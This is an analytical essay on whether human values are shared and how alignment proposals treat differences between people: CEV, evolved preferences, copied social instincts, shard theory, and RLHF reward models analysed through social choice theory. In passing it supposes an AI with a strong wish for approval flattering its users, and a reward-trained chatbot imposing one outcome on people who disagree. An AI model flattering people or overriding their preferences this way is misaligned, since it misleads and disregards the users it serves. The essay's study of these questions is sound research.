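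People who have difficulty guessing what others think can still care about them. Blair found that autistic children, like other children, reacted more strongly to pictures of distressed people than to neutral pictures. Psychopathy is roughly the reverse, since a person with it may know that someone is suffering and not mind. Two people can therefore seem to "lack empathy" for different reasons, and a single entry for empathy on a list of universals covers both understanding what others think and caring about them.

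The wish for company and approval can also be weak in people who harm no one. People with schizoid personality disorder may neither want nor enjoy close relationships, and may seem indifferent to praise and criticism. Someone like this might help an injured stranger and have no interest in being thanked. Many people without a diagnosis also prefer to be alone. Someone who cares about other people's pain may not care about their approval, and vice versa.

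### Weak motives or missing ones

Social motives might vary only in strength, like appetite, where everyone gets hungry but some people get much hungrier than others. Or some people might lack a social motive entirely, as some people lack a type of color receptor that most people have.

The comparison with appetite better fits selfish behavior in economic games. In the Zurich game, a student who valued a stranger's token at 40 percent of their own would have contributed nothing, just like a student who valued it at zero, so free riding there is poor evidence that a motive is missing. Baader and colleagues varied the costs and benefits, which is a much better way to detect a weak motive, and found one in most people. The rest might have no concern for others, or too little for 64 games to distinguish from noise.

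The evidence on psychopathy is harder to interpret. We would expect a continuum of scores if everyone had the same motives at different strengths. But a total score adds up many traits, so it could vary smoothly even if a few people had no capacity for guilt. Suppose 1 percent of people felt no guilt, and this added two points to their PCL-R score. Their totals would still overlap almost completely with everyone else's, because the other 19 items can add anything from 0 to 38 points.

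A 2013 experiment by Harma Meffert and colleagues is some evidence that psychopathic people have the capacity for empathy. The researchers scanned the brains of psychopathic offenders and other men while they watched short films of one hand touching another, sometimes lovingly and sometimes painfully. Brain regions involved in a person's own touch and feelings were less active in the offenders, but the difference became much smaller when the researchers asked them to try to feel what the people in the films felt. So the offenders seem able to respond to others' feelings but less inclined to do it. That would make empathy an existential universal even in many psychopaths. However, most people who call empathy a human universal mean wanting someone's pain to stop, which is different from being able to imagine it on request.

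I expect nearly everyone has some concern for other people, but the evidence doesn't rule out a small minority who have none.

Researchers could look for that minority by gradually lowering the price of helping. They might ask whether a person would give up one cent, in complete privacy, to spare a stranger a painful electric shock, and repeat the choice often enough to rule out carelessness. A person with weak sympathy should start helping once the price is low enough. If a distinct group of people never helped, even when it was free, the comparison with color vision would fit them.

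## Proposals that aim AI at a shared human nature

Because people differ in their sympathy, faith and moral concerns, anyone who builds a powerful AI system has to decide whose values it should serve. Some writers on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want, hope to avoid that choice by aiming at what people have in common. Such a target can be right about humanity and still attribute to a particular person a value they don't hold. It can also leave out the values that person doesn't share with everyone else, which is harmless if the system learns those values some other way or doesn't interfere with them.

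### Coherent extrapolated volition

Suppose Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition. Humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, had grown up longer together and were closer to the people they wish they were. Yudkowsky proposed that the first superintelligent AI should work out what those wishes would be and act where they agree.

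In principle, the AI would model every human mind and predict what each person would come to want. Some predictions would be uncertain, which Yudkowsky calls spread, and others would be self-contradictory, which he calls muddle. A prediction could also be too far from the person's present views for them to understand. Wishes cohere when many people strongly agree, with little spread or muddle, and few others strongly object.

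This is different from a majority vote. In Yudkowsky's example, a weak, muddled preference of 60 percent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10 percent. He gives no formula, but if each person in the majority counted for 1 and each in the minority for 7, the minority would win by 70 to 60. Preventing something would take less agreement than bringing it about, and where people's wishes diverged unpredictably, the AI would leave the options open. (Later in the same essay, he decided that some of these rules might not belong in the AI's starting design.)

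CEV doesn't depend on everyone wanting the same thing. Yudkowsky accepts that humanity may not want anything coherent, in which case the AI should fail safely instead of forcing an answer. But CEV is only useful if much disagreement would disappear under extrapolation. Yudkowsky thinks it might, because many disputes come from factual errors, poor reasoning, or impulses that people would rather not have. He also argues that the wishes of people who love everyone add up, while the wishes of groups who hate each other cancel out.

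Better information only removes some disagreements. Suppose two neighbors, Nadia and Tom, are considering a night curfew that would cost 5 units of freedom. Nadia gives safety a weight of 0.7 and freedom a weight of 0.3, and Tom does the reverse. Once they know all the facts, each of them judges the curfew by

value = weight on safety × safety gained − weight on freedom × 5

| Safety gained | Value to Nadia | Value to Tom |
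|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | −0.8 | −3.2 |
| 5 units | +2.0 | −2.0 |
| 15 units | +9.0 | +1.0 |

They agree if the curfew prevents almost no crime or a great deal of it. If it adds between about 2 and 12 units of safety, they disagree, however much they know and however fast they think. People will therefore converge only if most choices are lopsided or their individual weights move closer together.

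If Nadia and Tom became more like the people they wish they were, their weights could change, but not necessarily in the same direction. A devout woman may wish her faith were stronger, while her brother wishes he could lose what is left of his. *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation* (2014), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this part of the definition would make people differ more, and that coherence gets harder the further one extrapolates. One reply suggests first finding what humanity coherently wants, then extrapolating. That might make agreement easier to find, but the AI would compare people's wishes before correcting their mistakes.

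### Common machinery and conflicting wishes

Yudkowsky argues that human minds are alike in *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008), a short version of Tooby and Cosmides's common-design argument. He concludes that complex adaptations must be universal in any sexually reproducing species, except for differences between the sexes. He also cites Brown's list and the facial expressions on it, and ends by calling humans "very nearly clones".

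A commenter guessed that the essay was leading up to an argument for an objective human morality, and Yudkowsky replied that it wasn't. But readers may naturally take the essay as support for CEV, since minds with the same design might seem likely to reach the same conclusions.

One reader of the essay pointed out that a gene can spread even if the gene it depends on is far from universal. If gene B gives a 5 percent advantage, but only to the 20 percent of people who have gene A, its average advantage is 1 percent. Selection can favor it as long as it doesn't harm people without gene A. This weakens Yudkowsky's claim that each part has to become nearly universal before the next can evolve.

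Another reader mentioned face blindness, which may affect about 2 percent of people and went largely unnoticed because those who have it find ways to hide it. Exceptions to other universals could be hidden too. A third suggested that people have so many adaptations that most may be missing several. If there are 200, and each is independently broken in 1 percent of people, then each is close to universal, but only about 13 percent of people have all 200 working.

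Kaj Sotala's *The Psychological Diversity of Mankind* (2010) challenged the essay's conclusion more directly, drawing on a book by Gregory Cochran and Henry Harpending. Cochran and Harpending accept, as the essay does, that humans have probably not had time to evolve new complex adaptations in the last 50,000 years, but they argue that minor adaptations can spread quickly and have powerful effects. Such small differences could matter a lot for CEV, because different weights are enough to make Nadia and Tom disagree.

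Even identical minds could want incompatible things. Two parents who love their children equally will each want their own child to get the last place at a good school, because the same motive refers to a different child in each case. Knowing more wouldn't resolve the conflict, though a shared sense of fairness might lead both parents to accept a lottery. Shared psychology therefore can't guarantee that people's extrapolated wishes cohere, even if the essay is right about how much of it people share.

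Yudkowsky took seriously the possibility that people's wishes would cohere around something bad. If only 20 percent of people cared about being nice, he asked, might the other 80 percent agree to exclude the 20 percent from the process? He thought that programmers who ruled this out in advance would be imposing their own values on humanity. His main safeguard was a possible "Last Judge", a person who would look at the predicted outcome and could stop the AI.

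As Yudkowsky defines it, CEV starts from a model of each person, so it doesn't misdescribe individuals. But it can overrule them, and he warns that the result may not match any individual's best decision. A simpler version could easily misdescribe people. Yudkowsky suspects that a rough statistical picture of the population would be enough for emergency measures, which seems reasonable for something like preventing extinction. He also suggests that if CEV failed, programmers might extrapolate from an "idealized generic human" instead, which would remove most of the disagreement by leaving out the people who disagree.

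### Evolved preferences as a definition of human values

In the LessWrong post *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* (December 2025), Roger Dearnaley complains that nobody can tell whether CEV would converge, or on what. To give scientists something they could investigate, Dearnaley proposes defining human values as the set of evolved adaptations that shape which outcomes people prefer. Examples include a liking for flowers, honesty, temperatures around 75°F and freedom within limits. Some of these adaptations serve the individual, who might want all the money in every bank in town. Others are compromises that let people live together, such as the rule that most of that money belongs to somebody else.

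Dearnaley describes much of evolutionary psychology as plausible but untested stories, and doesn't claim that researchers already know what these adaptations are. Dearnaley proposes that AI systems whose goal is already to help should complete the research. In the comments, Dearnaley explains that the definition covers what the great majority of people share and leaves out what they disagree about.

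The result is a partial ordering, which ranks some pairs of outcomes and leaves others unranked. Take three possible futures:

- In the first, everyone dies.
- In the second, people have a great deal of personal freedom but weak communities.
- In the third, people have close communities that limit their freedom.

Shared human preferences put extinction below both of the other futures. They don't rank the free society against the close-knit one, and Dearnaley gives this kind of trade-off as an example of what they leave open. There are six ways to rank three outcomes from best to worst without ties. The partial ordering rules out the four that don't put extinction last, and leaves two:

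1. free society, close-knit society, extinction
2. close-knit society, free society, extinction

Each additional acceptable future would multiply the number of rankings left open. The ordering is useful for avoiding disasters, but it can't settle most of the questions people vote on.

An AI that has to act may need more than a partial ordering. Many designs use a utility function, which ranks all outcomes by giving each one a number. Dearnaley says that an aligned AI's utility function should be one of the many compatible with the shared ordering. A function that scores extinction at 0, the free society at 60 and the close-knit society at 61 is compatible. But an AI that maximized it would choose the close-knit society for everyone, including people who would hate living there. The definition leaves out those people's preferences between the two societies, but the AI would treat them as if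 they preferred the close-knit one.

The problem is smaller if the AI leaves the unranked pairs unranked and lets people choose. Dearnaley leans this way, and thinks an AI should avoid irreversible choices that people might regret. But neighbors can't live under two different sets of laws, so somebody has to make some of these choices for everyone. One commenter argued from politics that people are probably split closer to 50–50 than to consensus on values they can't satisfy individually.

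The shared part can also be wrong about a minority. Dearnaley mentions the possibility that 96 to 98 percent of people have the genes for the shared values and 2 to 4 percent have different versions, and admits that the post doesn't say what to do about them. Among eight billion people, that minority would number 160 to 320 million. The minority could also be different for each value. If the definition included 20 values and each was independently present in 97 percent of people, only about 54 percent would have all 20, and the definition would be wrong about nearly half of humanity in at least one respect.

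Dearnaley partly answers this by suggesting that some shared values could be conditional. If growing up in a dangerous society makes people care more about social cohesion, the definition could include that rule instead of one fixed level of concern. Such a conditional universal would describe individuals better than a single average, but to apply it, the AI would need information about each person's childhood.

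Another commenter objected that evolved preferences include loyalty to one's own tribe, so an AI that learned them might favor one group over another. Dearnaley replied that in a world with billions of people and nuclear weapons, the sensible "tribe" is the whole species. This is a judgment about which evolved preferences people should extend or override, though it may be good advice. Dearnaley accepts that some evolved preferences, such as the taste for sugar and fat, now harm us, and says that in those cases the AI should discuss with us what we would want if we knew more and thought faster, which brings back much of CEV.

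### Copying social instincts

Steven Byrnes, a researcher at the Astera Institute, wants to understand the innate motives behind human kindness well enough to build something similar into AI. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026) divides the brain into two systems. One includes the cortex, starts out random and learns. The other includes the hypothalamus and brainstem, and its logic is specified by genes. Byrnes thinks social instincts belong to the second system and underlie compassion, friendship, spite, norm-following and the sense of justice.

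Byrnes's *Social drives 1* compares the innate system to the reward function in reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns by trial and error to get more reward. The brain's reward function makes pain bad and eating when hungry good, along with dozens of other things. Byrnes thinks working out its social part could help align artificial general intelligence, AI that can do roughly everything people can.

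In the 2024 version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes illustrates two drives using a man called Ahmed. The drive for compassion is roughly "I want Ahmed to feel pleasure", and the drive to feel liked or admired is roughly "I want Ahmed to feel pleasure upon thinking about me". Byrnes hypothesizes that one brain circuit could produce both, because it is most active at moments like eye contact, when Ahmed is probably thinking about the person looking at him. It is hard to explain how an innate circuit could respond to Ahmed's feelings, since nobody is born with a concept of Ahmed.

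Some people seem to have very little compassion, so it matters whose instincts researchers would copy. But people with psychopathy are less of a problem for this proposal than for a list of universals. Researchers could study compassionate people and compare them with people who lack compassion to see what is missing. The instincts would be the AI's own motives, so it could want a callous man to be happy without assuming that he shared its compassion.

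Deciding how strong to make each instinct is harder. In the Zurich public goods game, most students' sympathy for strangers seemed too weak by itself to make them contribute. An AI with the same level of sympathy and much more power could be dangerous. Byrnes calls his proposed mechanism the "compassion / spite circuit", so a faithful copy might also include a capacity for spite. A strong wish for admiration could make an AI flatter its users. Designers would probably want more compassion than average, less need for approval, and no spite. Few if any humans have that character, and designers couldn't infer how strong to make an instinct from the fact that it is universal.

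Copying human compassion into an AI therefore doesn't teach it what individual people are like. An AI could want Ahmed to feel pleasure without knowing whether he would rather have a surprise party or an evening alone. The danger is that it would guess from its own motives. If it strongly wanted approval, it might keep praising someone who is indifferent to praise.

### Shard theory and inherited values

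Shard theory is about how people acquire their values, rather than which values an AI should have. Quintin Pope developed it with Alex Turner, then at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. AXRP (2023), a podcast that interviewed Pope, describes the theory as focusing on similarities between AI training and human learning within a lifetime.

CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) explains the theory with the example of a friend's smile. Seeing the smile activates a person's reward system. The brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the reward, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke, so that they have more influence on what the person does in similar situations later. Pope and Turner call such an influence a shard, and think human values consist of many shards, each active only in some contexts.

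Pope and Turner assume that genes specify some crude reward circuits and that most other circuits in the brain start out close to random. Their main reason is that abstract concepts, such as death, form in parts of the brain that genes can't specify in advance. Newborns blink without learning how, but they aren't born afraid of death in the abstract. Pope and Turner therefore doubt that genes directly build a fear of death, or many of our other values.

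The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller objected in 2022 that this comes too close to treating the mind as a blank slate. He pointed to twin studies that find moderate heritability for political, religious and moral values. He also argued that if genes only set up a few reward circuits before birth, heritability should fall as people gain experience. Instead, the heritability of intelligence rises from about 20 percent in infancy to about 80 percent in adulthood.

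Pope replied that the theory doesn't require everyone to have the same reward circuits, and that he expected genetic differences to explain about half the variation in a typical trait, including values. Breeders have domesticated foxes by selecting for tameness, which he took as evidence that reward circuits vary genetically within a species. Turner added that mathematical ability is heritable although evolution presumably never built a mechanism for mathematics. Inherited differences in how brains learn could explain that and also affect values.

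A simple model shows how this could work. Suppose Mara and Jon both start with no interest in company. Because of a genetic difference, a friend's smile is worth 1.0 to Mara and 0.6 to Jon. After each smile, the value they place on company changes by this rule:

new value = old value + 0.1 × (reward − old value)

| Smiles so far | Mara | Jon | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
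| 20 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.35 |

Nobody was born valuing company, but their genes lead them to value it differently. The gap grows with experience, while any random initial differences would shrink, so heritability could rise with age. Real people don't all get the same number of smiles, which would add differences unrelated to genes.

The reply answers Miller's objection about heritability, but it doesn't show that shard theory is right about the brain. Genes that built a fear of death directly could also vary between people and produce the same twin correlations. Better evidence would come from testing whether particular motives appear before a person has had experiences that could teach them.

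Miller was right, though, that an account of human values has to leave room for inherited differences. If shard theory allows for them, the way people learn may be universal, but their rewards and experiences differ. The theory then doesn't describe any individual's values, since predicting them would require knowing that person's rewards and experiences. If developers trained an AI with a copy of Mara's reward circuits, it might come to enjoy company as much as she does, but it would still have to find out how much Jon enjoys it.

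## What one reward model learned from many people represents

A developer could find out how much Mara and Jon enjoy something by asking them to choose between options. Companies teach chatbots what people like in roughly the same way. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators read two answers to the same question and pick the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which gives higher scores to answers it predicts people will prefer, and then train the chatbot to give answers that score highly. The reward model usually learns from the pooled choices of many annotators, with no record of who made which choice.

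### From choices to scores

Suppose a reward model gives two answers the scores r(A) and r(B). The usual formula, called the Bradley–Terry model, sets the probability that someone picks A over B at

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

This is the logistic function of the gap between the scores. A gap of 0 gives 50 percent, a gap of 1 gives 73 percent and a gap of 3 gives 95 percent. Training adjusts the scores until the choices people actually made are as probable as possible. Each comparison adds a penalty of

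ln(1 + e^−(r(chosen) − r(rejected)))

The penalty is 0.69 if the two scores are equal, 0.31 if the chosen answer scores 1 point higher, and 1.31 if it scores 1 point lower. In practice, r is a large neural network that takes the question and the answer as input, so it can also score answers that nobody has compared.

The formula has only one r for everyone, so when annotators disagree, it treats them as people with the same preferences who sometimes pick the wrong answer by chance. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this makes annotators interchangeable. That assumption is fair when the question is whether a sum is correct, but not when the question is whether to have children. Noise in the Stroop task could make similar people look different, whereas a reward model makes the opposite mistake by treating real differences as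 noise. Some developers keep only the majority's choice for each pair, which makes a 60–40 split look the same as unanimous agreement.

### A mild majority and an intense minority

Suppose 60 percent of people prefer A by 1 unit, 40 percent prefer B by 5 units, and everyone always picks the answer they prefer. A wins 60 percent of the comparisons, so the gap that fits best is

r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41

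in favor of A. But the average benefit of getting A instead of B is

0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 5 = −1.4

People would be better off on average with B, if we can compare units between people. The fitted gap would still be 0.41 even if the minority preferred B by 500 units.

Training the chatbot can then amplify the error. In an idealized version, training multiplies the chance of each answer by e^(s × r), where s is the strength of the training. If the chatbot was equally likely to give A or B beforehand, it gives A 60 percent of the time when s is 1, and 98 percent of the time when s is 10.

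*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a more realistic case. A company trains a chatbot to help students apply to American colleges, and most of its customers are well off. These customers slightly prefer answers that don't mention the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Most users benefit a little, but poorer students may never hear about aid they need.

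The scores can improve if people choose less reliably. Suppose each person in the first example follows the logistic formula. Those who prefer A by 1 unit pick it only 73 percent of the time, while those who prefer B by 5 units pick B more than 99 percent of the time. A then wins 44 percent of comparisons, and the model correctly scores B higher, though by 0.24 instead of 1.4. People make most of their mistakes when they don't care much, so the mistakes contain information about how strongly they feel. If everyone were twice as sensitive to the difference between the answers, A would win 53 percent of comparisons and the model would again wrongly score A higher.

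### A compromise that the scores miss

Now suppose there are three answers. Half the people rank them A, M, B and the other half rank them B, M, A. Every pair splits 50–50, so all three answers get the same score. The scores don't show that nobody ranks M last.

M might be an excellent compromise or a poor one. Suppose each person values their favorite at 10 and their least favorite at 0, so A and B are each worth 5 on average. M is by far the best answer for the group if everyone values it at 9, and by far the worst if everyone values it at 1. The comparisons are identical in both cases, and they would also look the same if nobody cared about any of the answers and everyone chose at random.

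Recording two comparisons from each person would help. Anyone here who picks A over M will also pick M over B, whereas an indifferent person's two choices would be unrelated. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the types of people in a population. But developers can use this method only if they know which choices came from the same person.

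### A voting rule nobody chose

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a reward model trained on pooled comparisons ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule named after an 18th-century Frenchman, Jean-Charles de Borda. In this setting, an answer's Borda count is the share of comparisons it wins against the other answers on average. The reason is fairly simple. If the model predicted that an answer would win less often than it really does, raising its score would improve the fit. So at the best fit, every answer's predicted win rate equals its actual one. Since higher scores mean higher predicted win rates, ranking answers by score is the same as ranking them by how often they win. (The key step goes back to Ernst Zermelo's work on tournaments in 1929.)

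A Borda count sometimes gives the same ranking as average benefit, for instance when people's opinions are spread around the average in the same way for every answer. The Pell Grant example doesn't meet this condition, because a few people care about the grant far more than the rest do. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from anonymous comparisons alone. An and Du (2026) stress in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that developers end up with a voting rule like the Borda count even when they mean to stay neutral about how to combine people's preferences.

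Borda counts tend to favor widely acceptable answers, but whether a compromise such as M wins can depend on which answers people compare, even if nobody's opinion changes. Suppose we add a fourth answer that everyone ranks just below M. M now wins two-thirds of its comparisons on average, while A and B still win half, so M comes first. If the extra answer were a slightly worse copy of A instead, A would come first. Halpern and colleagues think this is a real problem for chatbots, which produce many near-copies of the same answer, and describe a method that gives less weight to answers that closely resemble many others.

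Majority preferences can also form a cycle. If three people rank three answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce these preferences, because A would have to score higher than itself. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a 2025 result that such cycles become almost certain as the number of annotators grows. That can't be true of every population, since people who all share one ranking never produce a cycle.

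A reward model can fail to learn even a preference that every annotator shares. The Borda result assumes that each answer has its own score, but a real reward model has to score millions of answers with the same network. If it has learned that people like thorough answers, it might score a long wrong answer above a short correct one, even though every annotator would prefer the correct one. Halpern and colleagues describe proofs that this can happen in simple reward models and in some more complex ones.

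### How much the average person loses

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) describes the reward model as fitting a "mythical" user whose preferences best explain everyone's choices. It examines how much real users could lose on average when a chatbot serves this imaginary one. Its measure, distortion, is the highest average benefit any chatbot could provide, divided by the average benefit the trained one provides. A distortion of 2 means people get half the benefit they could have had, on average.

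Benefits in their model run from 0 to 1, and a number β measures how reliably people pick what they prefer. If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β / 2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

When β is 5, people choose a perfect answer over a worthless one more than 99 percent of the time, and the formula gives about 2.5, so in the worst case people get about 40 percent of the possible benefit. When β is large, RLHF can do roughly twice as badly as this limit. It can do far worse if developers restrict how far training moves the chatbot from its starting point, as they usually do.

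In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues partly defend RLHF. They show that the extreme losses arise when annotators compare answers unlike those the chatbot would have given before training. If the compared answers match the chatbot's, RLHF comes within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee. Disagreement among users alone therefore does not make RLHF fail badly on average. But a small group can do very poorly even when the average is close to its best value, as the students who need Pell Grants might.

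### Whose views the models express

These results show only what could happen. Researchers test whose views trained models express by giving them questions from surveys of people. A chatbot's answers also depend on the text it learned from and any written principles its company used, so the results can't be attributed to the reward model alone. Some direct evidence about reward models comes from *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025), which found that they matched the opinions of several demographic groups poorly and sometimes rewarded harmful stereotypes, and that describing a group in the prompt didn't fix this.

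The most useful study for our purposes compared models with people one at a time. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, used answers from 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. They put the same questions about values and opinions to ten commercial models, 20 times each, and took each model's most common answer. For every person and question, they scored the match as

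match = 1 − (distance between the answers / number of options)

and averaged the scores over the 39 questions that all the models had answered. Average matches ranged from 0.58 to 0.75, depending on the model. People who were richer, better educated or less religious tended to match better.

| Groups compared | Difference in average match |
|---|---|
| Swedes and Bulgarians | 0.090 |
| Protestants and Muslims | 0.051 |
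| People most and least comfortable on their income | 0.039 |
| Women and men | 0.010 |

On a scale with six options, the gap between Swedes and Bulgarians is about half a step per question. Wightman and colleagues also tried to predict how well each person would match a model. Country alone explained 7 to 28 percent of the variation, depending on the model. Country and 15 social characteristics, including age, education and religion, explained 28 to 43 percent. These facts did not predict the rest, which includes noise in people's answers. A company could therefore make its model match every country equally well and still have it match some people within a country much better than others.

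A high average match also doesn't necessarily mean that a model often gives the same answers as people do. Suppose half the people answer 1 on a five-point scale and half answer 5. A model that answers 3 agrees exactly with nobody but scores 0.6 with everyone, which is the same average as a model that answers 1 and agrees exactly with half the people. The model with the highest average in the study, Claude Opus 4.7, tended to choose the middle of the scale. Wightman and colleagues found that people's own tendency to give extreme answers mostly didn't explain the differences between groups.

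Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, made a broader comparison, between 106 models and about 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey. They queried each model 150,000 times in 625 scenarios and converted the models' and people's answers into scores on Schwartz's ten values. The people fell into five types. In the main comparison, nine of the 12 models that the researchers classed as closed-source were closest to the rarest type, which values excitement, power and independence and includes about 10.5 percent of people. But these 12 models were on average almost twice as far from the human average as a typical person is, and most models were further from every country than any two countries were from each other.

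Zhang and colleagues also found that 11 of 21 representative models gave less varied answers than the people of any country. This matters when a model stands in for a population, but it isn't surprising, because one person answering repeatedly would also vary less than a nation. The researchers also compared three models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Answers became more concentrated in all three, which is a better sign that training narrows a model's views.

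These studies share some weaknesses. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* used only English prompts, for example, and *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) cites evidence that small changes in wording can shift a model's answers considerably. The exact distances are less reliable than the general finding that models match some people much better than others.

Part of the problem may be the answers that annotators choose between. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) found that the answers in existing data sets are too similar to show how people differ, even in two of the main ways that values vary around the world. If both answers to a question about marriage assume that couples should please themselves, a traditional grandmother can only pick the one she dislikes less, and the data set will count her choice as a preference without showing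 what she wants.

### When one model is enough

A single model loses little where people want the same thing. If everyone ranks an answer first, it wins every comparison and gets the highest Borda count. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) proved a more general bound for a related method that trains on comparisons without first reducing them to one score. If the best single answer gives people, on average, 0.02 less than their own favorites would, then with plenty of data and a β of 5, the method falls short of that best answer by at most about 0.03. They also tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees. When everyone got the same mix of coffees, the worst-served group had a distortion of 1.28, which means it lost a bit over a fifth of what its best fixed mix would have provided.

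This defense works best for person-level universals that make people want the same thing. Nearly everyone wants to breathe and avoid pain, so a reward model that pools their choices should represent almost any of them well on these points. The defense doesn't work for most society-level universals. Every society has religion, but if annotators compare a devout answer with a secular one, the scores will depend on how many of them are devout. A shared capacity, as with existential universals, isn't enough either, because people who can all enjoy music may still want very different amounts of it.

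Sharing the same values doesn't help much either. Nadia and Tom both value safety and freedom, but Nadia gives more weight to safety. If half the annotators were like her and half were like Tom, they would split evenly on the curfew that adds 5 units of safety, and the reward model would give the same score to having the curfew and not having it. The equal scores would make the choice look unimportant, even though Nadia and Tom both care about it.

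To represent a conditional universal, a reward model needs information about the condition. Suppose everyone who grew up in danger prefers cautious advice and everyone else prefers bold advice. The rule has no exceptions, but a model whose input doesn't include how people grew up will score the advice by how common dangerous childhoods were among the annotators. If the input did include this, one model could serve both groups.

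A preference that nearly everyone shares can still be a bad guide if the exceptions have a lot at stake. Suppose 97 percent of people prefer a recipe with peanuts by 1 unit, and 3 percent are allergic and would lose 50 units by eating it. The reward model would score the peanut recipe about 3.5 higher, although peanuts make people worse off by 0.53 units on average. Before relying on a preference that is nearly universal, a developer should check how it would affect the people who don't share it.

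Another argument for a single model, which doesn't depend on people agreeing, is that some public systems need one standard. A benefits office shouldn't tell two people in the same situation different things about what they are owed because one of them prefers good news. Halpern and colleagues mention concerns that personalization could narrow what people read and reinforce what they already believe.

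But the need for one standard doesn't justify using pooled comparisons to set it. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) argues that the real question is whether a system is "aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost", and that institutions have to settle it in a way that lets the people affected object. That seems right, because a legislature can hear from the 40 percent who care five times as much and decide to protect them, whereas a reward model trained on anonymous choices contains no record that they cared more.

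## How much must be learned person by person

Suppose 51 percent of people prefer one answer to a question and 49 percent prefer another. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, point out that a chatbot that can't tell its users apart has two bad options. It can always give the more popular answer, which disappoints 49 percent of people every time, or it can give each answer as often as people prefer it, which disappoints everyone about half the time. A chatbot that could tell its users apart could give each person the answer they prefer.

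Developers can record more or less about each person:

| What the system learns | What it records about a person | What the person gets |
|---|---|---|
| One reward for everyone | Nothing | The same answer as everyone else |
| Several rewards that match the split of opinion | Nothing | A choice of answers, or one at random |
| One reward per demographic group | Their group | Their group's usual answer |
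| A few weights on shared components | A few numbers | Their own preference, if the components cover it |
| A separate model for each person | As much as it can get | Their own preference, given enough data |

### Matching the split of opinion

A developer who knows only how opinion divides can still do better than a single reward model. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, propose training a small set of reward models and giving each a share of the vote. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the share of the vote that goes to the first answer equals the share of people who prefer it. The error is the average over all pairs of

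(share of the models' vote for A − share of people who prefer A)²

A small set of models can come close to the true split. If we drew k people at random and copied each one's preferences into a reward model, the squared error would average at most 1/(4k), for the same reason that bigger polls are more accurate. Ten models would typically miss the true split by no more than about 16 percentage points, and 100 models by no more than 5. Nobody has even one person's full preferences to copy, so Halpern and colleagues train the models one after another, each on the splits that the earlier ones got wrong. In tests on four data sets, two to four models matched the splits better than any single model that always picks the same side could. Going beyond about six models made little difference.

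The method can't recover which views go together. Suppose half of all people want strict advice about raising children, and half want religious advice about death. A set with one strict, religious model and one lenient, secular model would be perfectly calibrated, but so would a set with one strict, secular model and one lenient, religious model. Without a record of who made which choice, the data fit both sets equally well.

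A company could use the set to show users several answers, or let them pick the model that suits them. It could also choose a model at random for each request, which keeps the range of answers wide but again disappoints everybody half the time.

People also vary in how sharply they distinguish between two answers, and standard training ignores these differences. *MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) learns a distribution of these sensitivities during training, without group labels. On a data set with varied opinions, the trained model fit most demographic groups better and did about as well as before on the overall average. But the method doesn't identify whether the person now asking a question feels strongly about it.

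### Groups as a substitute for people

Matching demographic groups may bring a model closer to individuals, but it can still be wrong about many of them. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, explain why a model has to match each group and not just the whole population. If 80 percent of one group and 20 percent of another equally large group prefer A, a model could swap the two groups' preferences and still match the overall 50–50 split. Similarly, a model that matched the 80–20 split within a group could still be wrong about as many as 40 percent of its members if it assigned the preferences to the wrong people.

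Group labels are weak guides to individuals, as we might expect given that most of the variation in values lies within societies. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) used 111,780 judgments by 5,002 Americans about whether online comments were toxic. Its basic model had a small set of parameters for each annotator on top of a shared language model. Adding parameters shared by annotators of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation did not significantly improve the predictions for any group. Randomly shuffled groups of the same sizes worked about as well as the real ones.

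That was a hard test for demographics, because the model already had about 22 judgments from each annotator. A follow-up, *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025), also tested people whose judgments the model had never seen. It combined five data sets in which 2,614 annotators had rated texts for qualities such as politeness and offensiveness. For annotators the model had seen, adding age, gender, race and education improved predictions slightly, and adding an ID number improved them much more. For new annotators, demographics gave almost no improvement over the text alone.

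The small gain for familiar annotators came mainly from people with an unusual combination of attributes. If only one annotator is a Hispanic woman aged 40 to 44 with a college degree, that description identifies her. The model had learned how these individual annotators rate texts rather than how their demographic groups do.

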